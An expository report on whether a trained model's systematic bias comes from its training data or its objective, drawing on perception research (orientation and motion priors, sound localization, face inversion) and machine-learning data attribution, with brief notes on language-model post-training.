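# Attributing a model's systematic bias to its training data or to its objective

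## What a systematic bias is and where it can come from

A trained machine-learning model can have a systematic bias, meaning that it repeatedly errs in the same direction. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a neural network to classify the velocity of moving images, and its speed estimates drop as a pattern gets fainter, even though the pattern moves no slower. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT began to put goblins into its metaphors far more often than earlier versions had. A bias like this could come from the examples the model learned from, the objective its training optimised, or the way its makers built it. Several fields have tried to tell these sources apart, but they use the same words for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

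### Systematic and random error

JCGM, the international committee that keeps the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. The rest is random error, which JCGM defines as varying unpredictably and which is usually assumed to average zero. By this definition, a trained model's bias can be systematic even if the size of the error changes from one input to the next. For example, a network has a systematic bias if its estimates are right for vivid patterns but increasingly too low as the patterns fade.

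Repeating a measurement helps separate systematic error from random error. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide for researchers who ask people what they eat, describes systematic error as a consistent departure from the truth in one direction, which no number of repeat measures will reduce. An investigator studying a trained model can test it on many inputs, or can retrain it from new random starting weights. Retraining guards against mistaking a quirk of one training run for a systematic bias, which is why Rideaux and Welchman trained ten networks on each set of image sequences when they studied the network's preferences for direction.

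An error is a departure from a true value, such as the actual speed of a moving pattern, but there is no true number of goblins for an answer about cooking. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) therefore defines bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, and points out that a system can deviate from one standard while meeting another. A self-driving car that learned only on the streets of Pittsburgh may match driving habits there very well and still be biased as a car for the whole United States. For a chatbot's vocabulary, somebody has to choose the standard, which might be the previous model's usage or that of human writers. "Systematic bias" therefore covers preferences as well as errors, provided that they lean the same way on average. A quirk is a distinctive habit of a model that nobody asked for, such as mentioning goblins.

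This report does not cover two other senses of "bias." Engineers call the additive constants inside a neural network its bias terms, though Rideaux and Welchman call them "offset terms" to avoid confusion with perceptual bias. In public debate the word usually means unfairness, and the encyclopedia OECS defines algorithmic bias by prejudicial, unjust or otherwise disparate outcomes for individuals or groups. A systematic bias can lead to unfair outcomes, but many systematic biases treat nobody unfairly.

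### Data, objective and construction

The training distribution is how often each kind of input, and each pairing of input and answer, occurs in the training data. The pairings are easy to forget when checking the data. For example, a collection of animal photographs may contain as many wolves as dogs but show most of the wolves on snow, so a model can learn to answer "wolf" whenever the ground is white.

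The objective is the quantity that training optimises. It may be a reward to maximise or a loss function to minimise. A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible error. Everything besides the data and the objective that shapes what a model learns is part of the learner's construction: the architecture (which units exist and how they connect), the input stage that turns the world into numbers, the initial weights, and the optimiser (the procedure for adjusting the weights).

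A single step of training draws on all of these at once. In Rideaux and Welchman's procedure the computer picks 100 examples at random, runs them through the network and scores the outputs with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

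new weight = old weight − α × (average slope of the loss over the 100 examples)

The learning rate α was 0.0001, the first layer's weights started as small random values, and training made 2,500 passes through the whole training set. The data affect this rule through the 100 examples, and the objective affects it through the slope. Construction determines the rest, including which weights exist, where they start and how far each step moves them.

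Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, follow such a step one stage further and work out what a small update on one training example does to the model's behaviour on some other input. To a first approximation,

change in behaviour ≈ −η × (behaviour signal) × (interaction) × (training signal)

where η is the step size. The training signal is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output on the training example, so it depends on the example's answer, on the model's current output and on the choice of loss. The interaction term measures how far a change of weights that alters the output on the training example also alters the output on the other input. That depends on the architecture and on the present state of the weights. The behaviour signal expresses how the behaviour under study varies with the output. The approximation holds only for small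 steps, and a real training run strings together a great many of them, but the multiplication is instructive. The same example has a different effect under a different loss, and the same training signal carries over to different inputs in a different architecture. There is no reason to expect a bias to divide neatly into a share for the data and a share for the objective.

### The observer model and the two meanings of "prior"

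Perceptual psychologists have their own way of dividing up the sources of bias. *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, by Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, describes an observer who sees a stimulus, such as a moving pattern, and forms a noisy internal measurement of it. The likelihood is how probable that measurement would be under each possible state of the world, such as each speed the pattern could have. The prior is what the observer expects before the present input arrives. The observer multiplies the two to get new probabilities for the possible speeds, then uses a loss function to choose the estimate with the lowest expected loss. The hand or voice adds further noise when the observer responds.

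A prior that favours slow speeds biases estimates of speed downwards. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero speed, the measurement noise is also bell-shaped, the loss is the squared error, and the measurement is 4 degrees per second. If the noise has the same variance as the prior, the best estimate is 2. If the noise has only a quarter of the prior's variance, the best estimate is 3.2. Fainter patterns give noisier measurements, so their estimates are closer to zero. This "slow-speed prior" is the classic account of why people underestimate the speed of faint patterns, and *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) reviews the motion illusions that it fits. A loss function that penalized overestimates more heavily than underestimates would also lower the estimates, and Acerbi and colleagues show that different combinations of prior, likelihood and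 loss can produce identical behaviour.

In machine learning, the observer's loss corresponds roughly to the objective, and the observer's prior corresponds less well to the training distribution. The observer applies its loss each time it makes an estimate, whereas a network's training loss is applied before anyone uses the network and affects later outputs only through the weights. The prior is a worse match because the word covers expectations with quite different origins. Seriès and Seitz write that the default expectations of human vision usually reflect learning over a lifetime but may also be innate.

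Their review contains evidence that some perceptual expectations are innate and that some can be learned. Both people and chickens interpret shading as if light came from above. Chickens raised with light from below interpreted shadows the same way as ordinary chickens, and the experimenters concluded that the expectation is innate. In humans, however, experimenters let volunteers touch the shapes they were looking at, and what the volunteers felt matched a light source 30 degrees away from the one they had assumed. Afterwards, their judgements by sight alone had shifted towards the new direction. Experience also changed people's expectation that objects move slowly. Volunteers who spent several days watching lines move at 8 degrees per second gradually lost their bias towards slow motion and then developed a bias towards fast motion, while a control group that watched lines at 4 degrees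 per second kept the original bias. Some expectations change even faster. *Learning What to See in a Changing World* reports that the best explanation of how people see an ambiguous stimulus is a model that continuously updates its priors from recent experience.

Rearing an animal in an altered world tests where an expectation comes from, whereas retraining an adult tests whether the expectation can still change, and an innate one might change too. In a trained model, an innate prior comes from how the learner was built, and a learned prior comes from the training distribution. Saying that a network "has a slow-speed prior" therefore describes its bias without identifying the cause.

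### Attribution by intervention

The training data cause a bias to the extent that changing the data, with all else fixed, changes the bias. The same definition applies to the objective and to any other part of the learner's construction. Counterfactual retraining tests this directly by training a new model with one ingredient changed and the rest held fixed. Rideaux and Welchman did this when they rotated their training photographs by 45 degrees and found that the network's preference for horizontal and vertical motion gave way to a preference for diagonal motion.

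Researchers on data attribution, the study of which training examples shaped which outputs, start from the same idea. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions (2025)* examines how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular example, and notes that retraining the model to find out usually takes too much computation. *GUDA (2026)*, a method for image generators, compares a model trained on everything with one trained without a whole group of examples. This comparison is closer to what attributing a systematic bias requires, because such a bias seldom depends on one example.

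Li and colleagues argue that an influence has no definite size until the investigator specifies which behaviour to measure, how to change the data or the objective, and what training process produces the new model from that change. The influence is then the new model's expected behaviour minus the old model's. They tested this on a classifier of clothing pictures that was simple enough for them to calculate the counterfactual models accurately. The ranking of the most influential examples changed when they removed an example instead of giving it extra weight, and changed again under some other measures of behaviour, so two investigators can reach different conclusions about the data's influence without either making a mistake.

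Holding all else fixed also takes work. To check its method for tracing outputs to training data, *LoRIF (2026)* compared each full-data model with models retrained without one example, keeping the initial weights and the order and grouping of examples the same. Repeating this from 50 random starts took 2,550 training runs to test 50 removed examples. Such runs can show how one specific model would have turned out on other data or how the learning algorithm would behave on average, and *MAGIC (2025)* separates these two questions. The average is usually the better target for a systematic bias, since an effect that appears from only one random start may be due to chance.

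Changing one ingredient at a time can miss a joint effect. A crossed design trains a model for every combination of two or more ingredients, so two data sets and two losses give four models. If switching the loss removes the bias with one data set but not with the other, neither ingredient alone explains the bias.

Sometimes "all else fixed" has no single meaning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning (2026)* deals with learners whose behaviour affects the data they later learn from, so changing one early example also changes the later data. An investigator can hold the later data fixed or let them change too, and these two experiments may give different answers. The goblin case has this problem because some of the rewarded model's outputs became examples for later training.

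### Language models, stage by stage

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a large body of text piece by piece, and the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the piece that comes next. The later stages are called post-training. Developers typically train the model to predict example answers, then have it generate its own answers and adjust it to increase a reward.

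For many purposes, nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers train a reward model. They show people pairs of answers to the same request and record which answer each person prefers. The reward model learns to predict these choices and to score any answer. Its scores then serve as the language model's objective.

A reward model is itself trained on data. Suppose a chatbot tends to give long answers because it was trained with a reward model that scores them higher. The chatbot's objective caused this bias, but the reward model may favor long answers because of the human comparisons it was trained on, the loss used to fit it, or its own design. If the bias came from the comparisons, it can be correctly attributed to both the chatbot's objective and the reward model's training data.

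Post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced, so a bias learned from the pretraining text is attributed to the data when analyzing pretraining and to the learner itself when analyzing post-training. The training examples are also harder to classify as data when a model learns by reward, because the model generates the answers it trains on. Any claim about the source of a language model's bias therefore has to specify the training stage.

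### What the answer decides

The source of a bias determines what a developer should change. New or reweighted examples will do little to correct a bias that comes from the loss, and a new loss may do little to correct one that comes from the architecture. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, objects to the common belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data set, partly because changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* adds that some biases should be kept. Engineers often choose a slightly biased method on purpose because its estimates vary less when data are scarce.

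A developer can also correct the outputs and leave the cause alone. JCGM allows a known systematic error to be corrected even if its cause is unknown. OpenAI did something similar when it added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. But such a correction fixes only the errors someone has noticed, and only in the settings where someone has applied it. Fixing the cause requires diagnosing it correctly, and the obvious diagnosis can be wrong. Rideaux and Welchman's network gave low speed estimates even though it had seen every speed equally often in training, so an engineer who blamed too many slow examples would have found nothing to rebalance.

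## The case that the bias reflects the training data

When a model has a systematic bias, people usually suspect its training data first, and there is a good argument for this. A model does well in training by learning the regularities in its examples. When it is later given a blurred, faint or unfamiliar input, those regularities are the best guide it has, so its answers lean towards whatever was common, or usually correct, in training. On this view, the bias reflects the training data, and a model without it would make more mistakes in the environment that data came from.

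Suppose 80 percent of the contours in a set of training images are vertical and 20 percent lean 10 degrees to the right. Some images are so blurred that they fit both descriptions equally well. A model that calls every blurred contour vertical is right four times out of five, and no other rule does better. But its errors all go in one direction, because it calls leaning contours vertical and never the reverse. It need not make any errors on sharp images, where the two kinds of contour can be told apart.

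The same reasoning works for a continuous range of orientations. If the measurement noise is bell-shaped with variance σ², and the observer reports the most probable orientation, then

estimate ≈ measurement + σ² × (slope of the logarithm of the prior)

The slope is positive where orientations become more common as the angle increases, so the estimate moves towards the more common ones. The shift grows with the noise, as it did for faint moving patterns, and vanishes where the prior is flat, including at the top of a peak and the bottom of a trough. A network can develop this bias without a programmed prior, because training that lowers the average loss over a set of examples moves the network towards the answers an ideal observer would give if its prior matched the frequencies in that set. The choice of loss determines whether the best answer is the most probable value, the average or something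 else.

### Orientation judgments and photographs

Orientation is the main test case because its statistics are easy to measure. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical (cardinal) edges than diagonal (oblique) ones. People also detect small tilts more easily near the cardinal orientations. This "oblique effect" occurs in many other animals, including cats, octopuses and goldfish.

Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli (2011) asked whether people also lean towards the cardinal orientations when they are uncertain, and whether the size of the lean fits the statistics of the world. Five observers, including two of the study's authors, looked at two arrays of about 37 small striped patches, one on each side of a central point, and judged whether the average orientation of the right-hand array was clockwise or counterclockwise of the left-hand one. All the patches in a low-noise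 array had the same orientation, while those in a high-noise array varied around their average with a standard deviation of roughly 22 degrees.

When both arrays were equally noisy, any bias affected them equally and cancelled out, so these trials measured only the precision of the judgments. The bias appeared in trials that paired a noisy array with a clean one, where the noisy array looked closer to the nearest cardinal than a clean array with the same average orientation. The difference reached 12 degrees at orientations between the cardinals and the diagonals, and was zero at the cardinals and diagonals, as the formula implies.

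The experimenters then estimated each observer's prior. They took the width of the observer's likelihood from the equal-noise trials and searched for the smooth prior that made the observer's choices in the mixed trials most probable. All five priors had peaks at horizontal and vertical. Separately, the experimenters measured the strongly oriented edges in 653 photographs of natural scenes and found a distribution with peaks and troughs similar in height to those of the fitted priors. For the pooled data, the distribution from the photographs predicted people's choices better than the fitted prior did, although it had no free parameters. A flat prior predicted either no bias or a small one in the wrong direction.

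They also simulated a population of neurons in which, as in the visual cortex, more neurons responded to cardinal orientations and those neurons were more narrowly tuned. A simple weighted vote of these neurons reproduced the human pattern of bias and precision without an explicit prior. A network can therefore store its experience in how many units it devotes to each orientation and how sharply they are tuned, and an investigator can look for it there.

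### Why a match is not enough

The match is a correlation, however close it is. *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) raises this objection and lists anatomical features that could explain the bias instead. The retina has a horizontal dividing line, the systems for balance and eye movement are organised partly around the horizontal axis, and the brain handles vertical and horizontal differences between the two eyes' images separately. Any of these might favour the cardinal orientations regardless of what the animal had seen.

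Experiments on animals support both sides. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* describes how kittens raised among only horizontal or only vertical lines became behaviourally "blind" to the other orientation, and how the effect on their neurons outlasted years of normal vision. But Henderson and Serences point out that animals raised among only diagonal lines keep some tuning for horizontal and vertical lines, and that raising animals in complete darkness can even increase the surplus of neurons tuned to them. In mice and ferrets, the oblique effect may start out strong and weaken with visual experience. Defenders of the data account can reply that evolution encoded the statistics of the visual environment in the genome, which may be true but makes the account much harder to refute.

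The human evidence has the same ambiguity. The observers' priors in the 2011 experiment resembled the statistics of natural scenes more than those of human-made scenes, so the experimenters suggested that the priors had adapted over very long timescales. One argument for an innate prior is that infants already show the oblique effect at 12 months. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* weakens this argument by showing that cardinal contours already dominate what infants see at three weeks of age, which gives them plenty of time to learn the prior by 12 months.

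Even if the data are responsible for a bias, many statistics of the same data could match it. Photographs with many vertical edges also tend to contain level horizons, upright objects and light from above. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) shows how easy it is to pick the wrong statistic. The study tested models that answer questions about images on the rotated letter E of an eye chart. They did well when the E faced right, and when they were wrong, they mostly gave the same direction. The paper attributes this partly to the surplus of horizontal and vertical edges in natural images. But an E consists of horizontal and vertical strokes whether it faces right, left, up or down, so that surplus cannot explain why the models favor one direction. The paper also mentions the usual poses of objects in training images, which is a better candidate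 because printed Es face right. It argues for its attribution but does not test it by retraining a model.

### Rotating the training images

If the data cause the bias, the bias should change when the data's statistics change. Henderson and Serences tested this with VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories. They made three versions of the collection: upright, turned 22.5 degrees counterclockwise, and turned 45 degrees. They masked every photograph with a soft-edged circular window because its borders would otherwise have added straight edges. They trained four networks on each version, from different random starts, and kept four untrained networks for comparison. The networks were trained only to name the object, so the objective did not involve orientation.

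To see how well each network distinguished orientations, the researchers showed it images filtered to contain a single orientation, with 48 images for each of 180 orientations. For every unit they calculated the Fisher information:

information at an orientation = (slope of the unit's average response)² ÷ (variance of its response)

A unit helps tell neighbouring orientations apart if its response changes steeply from one to the next and varies little among images of the same orientation. Adding up the contributions of all the units in a layer gives the layer's discriminability at each orientation.

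The networks trained on upright photographs discriminated orientations best near horizontal and vertical, and in those trained on rotated photographs these peaks shifted with the images, by 22.5 or 45 degrees counterclockwise. The units' preferred orientations also shifted, and the units that preferred the most common orientations were the most sharply tuned. The shifted biases were about as strong as the upright one. The preferred directions in Rideaux and Welchman's motion network also rotated with its training photographs.

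The experiment also tested the most obvious alternative explanation, the network's square pixel grid. The untrained networks had a weak cardinal bias in their later layers, which the grid might explain, but in the deepest layer the bias of a network trained on upright photographs was more than five times as large. If the grid were the main cause, the bias would still have peaked at horizontal and vertical when the photographs were rotated.

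Rotating the images is a good way to test whether the link is more than a correlation, because it changes so little. The objects, their colours and contrasts, the number of pictures in each category and the arrangement of parts within each object all stay the same, so none of these can explain why the peaks moved. But rotation turns everything in a photograph that has a direction, including horizons, tree trunks, shadows and the poses of animals. The experiment therefore shows that something directional in the images sets the position of the bias, but it doesn't prove that the frequency of edges is what matters. To separate edge frequency from the other directional features, an experimenter would need images with balanced edges and upright objects, or the reverse.

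Another limitation is that the researchers measured Fisher information, which shows where a network distinguishes orientations most finely. It does not show a systematic error, such as mistaking a blurred contour at 35 degrees for one at 45, and these networks never output an orientation. Such an error is plausible, because uneven tuning was enough to bias the estimates from the simulated neurons of 2011.

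The peaks also differ in shape from what the efficient coding hypothesis predicts. According to that hypothesis, a system with limited resources devotes more of them to common inputs. In the version that Henderson and Serences tested, Fisher information should be proportional to the square of the prior, and therefore highest exactly at the most common orientation. In the deep layers, it instead dipped at that orientation and peaked about 5 degrees to either side. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to detect common orientations more than to measure them precisely, which may be all that naming objects requires. Strong peaks were present after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps, and by the researchers' index the bias was largest at about 100,000 steps and then declined. The image statistics therefore determine where the bias lies, but its exact shape and strength seem to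 depend also on the task and the course of training, including the tendency of gradient descent to learn frequent features first.

### Networks raised in unnatural acoustic worlds

A bias can also reflect which answers usually go with which inputs. *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted* (Francl and McDermott, 2022) studies an example from hearing called the precedence effect. If two loudspeakers in different places each play a click, one a few thousandths of a second after the other, people hear a single click coming from the loudspeaker that played first. A common explanation is that echoes, which travel further than direct sound, arrive later and from misleading directions, so it makes sense to trust the sound that arrives first.

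Francl and McDermott trained ten networks to locate natural sounds in a virtual world. The sounds came from known positions in simulated rooms, with echoes and background noise, and passed through simulated human ears before reaching the networks. The training data contained no pairs of clicks like those used in the laboratory, and the researchers did not fit the networks to human data. The networks still showed the precedence effect. With clicks from 45 degrees to the left and right, they output a position in the middle when the clicks were simultaneous and the position of the leading click when there was a short delay.

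The researchers then trained networks in three altered worlds and repeated a whole set of classic hearing experiments on them:

| Training world | Where behaviour departed most from human behaviour |
|---|---|
| No echoes | The precedence effect disappeared completely, and the networks relied differently on the time difference between the ears |
| No background noise | The effect of a sound's range of frequencies on accuracy became abnormal |
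| Artificial sounds with a narrow range of frequencies | The effect of listening through another person's ears became abnormal |

Only the precedence effect is a systematic bias in the sense used here, and networks trained in the other two altered worlds still showed it. The remaining entries concern accuracy and the use of cues. For example, people judge a sound's height partly from how their own ears filter it, so they judge height less accurately when they listen through someone else's ears. Networks trained only on narrow-band sounds probably never learned those cues, so they had less accuracy to lose when the ears were changed.

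The bias towards the leading click came from the pairing of early sound with the correct answer. It cannot have come from a surplus of sounds on one side, because the sources were equally likely to lie in any direction around the listener. The altered training environments also allow a more specific attribution than rotation does, since removing echoes eliminated the precedence effect and removing noise did not. All three alterations made the networks worse at locating sounds recorded in a real conference room, which supports the idea that the human-like biases are useful in real environments.

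### Newer evidence for and against

In several studies from 2025, researchers chose the training statistics directly instead of taking them from natural scenes or rooms. In *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, the experimenters trained networks to remember a colour and report it after a delay, and made four evenly spaced hues more common than the rest. The trained networks behaved like people in the same task. Because the experimenters picked the common colours, no unnoticed feature of photographs could account for the result.

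*Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1* varies the stimulus distribution for both mice and a network. The researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of mice while showing them stripes, with either all orientations equally common or one more frequent. Discriminability rose around the frequent orientation, both in the mice and in a network trained to reconstruct stimuli drawn from the same two distributions. The network's objective also penalized activity, so its result depends on the objective as well as the data.

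Experience can quickly affect perception. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* reports that after people looked at one orientation for a prolonged period, they became better at distinguishing orientations near it and worse at distinguishing those further away. This change broadly suits the orientations likely to come next, based on a comparison with what people's eyes receive as they move around outdoors. A network trained to predict the next frame of a video showed the same change when given the same sequence of stimuli.

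If data cause a bias, more lopsided data should generally cause a stronger one. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* reports this pattern in simulated agents that learned to choose partners. The agents came to judge partners by colour instead of behaviour, and those trained in more biased communities discriminated more when the experimenters moved them to an unbiased one. They could not learn during this test, so the difference must have come from training. But agents given the strongest of several perceptual interventions chose mainly by behaviour, so the same kind of biased experience can affect learners differently depending on how they perceive the world.

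The hardest recent result for a simple version of the data account to explain comes from people judging the direction of motion. *Motion direction biases around the clock* found that participants' wrong answers favoured the cardinal directions in a first session, when all directions were equally frequent. In the next session, the experimenters made rightward motion more common. A learner that merely recorded frequencies should have guessed "rightward" more often when unsure, but participants made fewer rightward errors than before, probably because they were actively suppressing that answer. The study distinguishes learned from in-built priors, but a first session with equally frequent directions cannot show that a prior is innate, because the participants had already spent a lifetime watching things move.

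The statistics alone do not determine which way the errors lean. The 2011 observers judged noisy arrays to be closer to the cardinals, whereas *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* notes that people's estimates of orientation are often biased away from them. The same surplus of cardinal edges can produce both biases. If the visual system measures orientation more finely near vertical, a measurement slightly off vertical is compatible with a wider range of orientations on the diagonal side than on the vertical side. This asymmetric likelihood can push the estimate away from vertical even while the prior pulls it closer. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) obtained both kinds of bias from a single learned model whose prior and likelihood were not specified by hand. The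 paper attributes them to the interaction of the learned representation, internal noise and the loss used in decoding. On that account, the training data make certain orientations special, but the loss helps determine whether the model's errors lean towards or away from them.

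## The case that the objective produces the bias

If two models learn from identical data and lean in different directions, the data cannot explain the difference. This is the best argument for blaming the objective, and the blurred contours from the data account illustrate it. Of these contours, 80 percent are vertical and 20 percent lean 10 degrees to the right, and a model has to give all of them the same answer. Even with the same images, the best answer depends on the loss. If the loss is the size of the error, the average loss is lowest at 0 degrees, and the model's answers are on average 2 degrees too far to the left. If the loss is the square of the error, the average loss is lowest at 2 degrees, and the errors cancel out on average. If the loss is the size of the error, but errors to the left count five times as much as errors to the right, the average loss is lowest at 10 degrees,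 and the answers are on average 8 degrees too far to the right.

The choice of loss matters here only because the images are blurred. On sharp images, the true orientation minimizes all three losses. So even on this argument, the data contribute to the bias, because they determine what the model is uncertain about.

### How the loss shifts an ideal observer's estimates

Perceptual psychologists have worked out in some detail how a prior and a loss combine. Hahn and Wei (2022), in *A unifying theory explains seemingly contradicting biases in perceptual estimation*, show that a Bayesian observer's bias is the sum of three parts: attraction to the prior, repulsion from values that the observer encodes precisely, and regression away from the ends of a bounded scale. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, give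 the formula for squared-error loss and small noise. Far from the ends of the scale it reduces to

bias ≈ (1/J) × (slope of the logarithm of the prior) + (slope of 1/J)

where J is the Fisher information, the measure of how finely the observer distinguishes neighbouring values. The first term is the attraction that pulls noisy orientations towards the cardinals, with 1/J in the place of the noise variance. The second term is the repulsion, the push away from finely measured values that comes from an asymmetric likelihood. Close to an end of the scale both terms weaken and the third part takes over, pushing estimates inwards.

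Tong and colleagues apply this to the familiar human tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If all probabilities are equally common, the prior is flat and the attraction is zero. If the observer also encodes a probability p as its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with noise of variance σ², the formula gives a bias of 2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). When σ² is 0.1, the observer's average estimate of a 10 percent chance is about 11.4 percent, and its average estimate of a 90 percent chance is about 88.6 percent. The frequencies of the stimuli could not account for this bias, because they are all equal.

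Squared error belongs to a family of losses in which the penalty is the size of the error raised to some power p. (This p is an exponent, not the probability above.) When the noise is Gaussian and constant after encoding, as in Tong and colleagues' model, the small-noise calculation for any exponent of 1 or more gives the same attraction as squared error and (p + 2)/4 times the repulsion. Once the observer has its measurement, the probability of the remaining possibilities falls off more slowly on the side where encoding is less precise. A higher exponent penalizes rare, large errors more heavily, so the best estimate moves further towards that long tail. For the 10 percent chance, the average estimate is about 11.1 percent with an exponent of 1, 11.4 percent with an exponent of 2 and 12.2 percent with an exponent of 4.

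The exponent can also reverse a bias. If J is proportional to the prior, so that the observer encodes common values more precisely, attraction and repulsion act in opposite directions. With an exponent of 1, the repulsion is three quarters as strong as the attraction, and estimates are biased towards common values. With an exponent of 2, the two cancel. With an exponent of 4, the repulsion is one and a half times as strong as the attraction, and estimates are biased towards rare values.

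Morais and Pillow, in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, found a similar reversal in simulations with 200 random priors. They compared three ways of turning the same probabilities into an estimate, each of which is best for a different loss: the most probable value for a loss that treats all errors alike, the median for absolute error, and the mean for squared error. When J was proportional to the square of the prior, the most probable value was biased towards common stimuli, the mean was biased away from them, and the median had almost no bias. They assumed a slightly different kind of noise than Tong and colleagues did, which shifts the points where the biases cancel but doesn't change the order of the three estimators.

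Changing the data affects a different part of the formula, the prior. Tong and colleagues asked 26 people to judge the proportion of coloured dots in a display, and drew the proportions from a distribution with two peaks. The prior they recovered from the answers followed the new distribution, while the recovered encoding kept its old shape, with the finest discrimination near 0 and 100 percent. All their models assumed squared error, however, so the experiment separates the prior from the encoding but does not test the loss.

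### Opposite biases from different tasks

The loss in these calculations acts when the observer chooses an answer. An objective can also act earlier, by shaping what the observer encodes precisely. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, in *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder*, start from the efficient coding hypothesis and assume that the brain distributes its limited precision in the best way for the task. In their model, the observer always reports the mean of the remaining possibilities. If the best distribution makes J proportional to the prior raised to the power γ, then

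bias ≈ (1 − γ) × (1/J) × (slope of the logarithm of the prior)

so the bias changes direction when γ passes 1. The prior is the same throughout, and each task has its own γ:

| Task that the encoding serves | γ | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a value, with squared-error loss | 2/3 | Towards common values |
| Detect the smallest possible difference between values | 1 | None |
| Choose the larger of two values and receive that value as the reward | 4/3 | Towards rare values |
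| Choose the larger of two values for a fixed reward | 2 | Towards rare values |

The powers differ because small errors matter more in one task than in the other. Someone who confuses two nearly equal values loses almost nothing if the reward is the value chosen, but the whole reward if only a correct choice earns one. The second task therefore favors devoting more precision to the most common values, which strengthens the repulsion until it outweighs the attraction.

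*Repulsion from the Prior* is also the title of a critique, *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017), which objects that results of this kind contradict basic laws of probability. One such law does limit them. If an observer reports the mean of the remaining possibilities, then

average of (error × distance of the true value from the prior's mean) = −(mean squared error)

The right-hand side is negative whenever there are errors, so on balance the errors must point inwards, towards the mean of the prior. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford accept this, and their simulations show it. In the tasks with a γ above 1, estimates were biased outwards for values near the mean but inwards for values further away. Their formula doesn't capture this reversal because it holds only near the mean and for small noise. The "none" in the table is also approximate, since the simulated bias for that task was slightly inwards.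 An objective can therefore bias estimates away from common values over only part of the range.

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's main human evidence comes from an experiment by Brayanov and Smith. When people compared the weights of two objects, their judgments were biased away from their expectations, but when a task required them to estimate weight implicitly, their estimates were biased towards them. Changing the task does not change what people have learned about weights over a lifetime, so this result appears to support the view that the objective produces the bias.

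Other models, though, explain biases without changing the objective. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* describes an earlier model by Wei and Stocker in which the loss is always the squared error and the kind of noise determines the direction of the bias. Noise in the stimulus, such as low contrast, produces attraction, and noise inside the observer produces repulsion. Two tasks could easily differ in their noise as well as in their objective. A related model accounts for the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. *The size-weight illusion and beyond* treats the illusion as repulsion from an expectation that the objects have the same density, and computes the bias from the prior with the same formula for every task.

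In Morais and Pillow's analysis, the best distribution of precision also depends on the limit on the observer's resources, so different objectives combined with different limits can lead to the same encoding. Wei and Hahn (2024) point out in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* that an unknown loss can be confounded with the prior, which also makes the loss hard to recover from behaviour. The theory thus proves that an objective can reverse a bias, but researchers cannot give a person a new objective and repeat their development, as they can by retraining an artificial network.

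### Networks trained for different tasks

*Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) turns this into a general strategy. A researcher picks a known feature of human perception, trains networks on a task that people also perform, and checks whether the feature appears without being built in. If it appears in networks trained for one task but not in those trained for another, it is probably a consequence of getting good at the first task. The strategy can explain why a perceptual system has a feature, but it doesn't settle how the brain acquired it, since evolution and individual learning could both have done the optimising.

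The face inversion effect has been the main test case. People recognise upside-down faces much less accurately than upright ones, and inversion impairs their recognition of other objects less. Psychologists long took this as a sign that the brain has special machinery for faces. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, tested whether the effect results from optimisation for recognising faces. They trained one network to tell individual people apart, a second to categorise objects, and a third to categorise objects and label every face simply as a face. Only the network trained to identify people showed the inversion effect, although the third network had seen just as many faces.

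Two more experiments show that the inversion effect has little to do with faces as such. Dobs and colleagues report that a network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars, and that networks trained on inverted faces did better with inverted faces than with upright ones. The second result is hard to explain by the objective alone, because the task was still to identify faces and inverting the training images was enough to reverse the effect. Vision Sciences Society's *The development of categorical object representations*, which summarises Dobs's work, says that networks need both experience with faces and training to identify them. In the terms of a crossed design, this is a joint effect, in which the task determines whether there is an inversion effect and the images determine its direction.

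The two networks with equal face experience saw similar numbers of faces, but one learned a different answer for each person and the other learned the same answer for everyone. The pairing of inputs with answers is part of the training distribution, so in that sense changing the task also changes the data, and the loss function need not change at all. Giving the face-detecting network human-like recognition would require people's names, which adjusting the penalty for each error would not supply. The experiment rules out exposure to faces as a sufficient cause, which is an important result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

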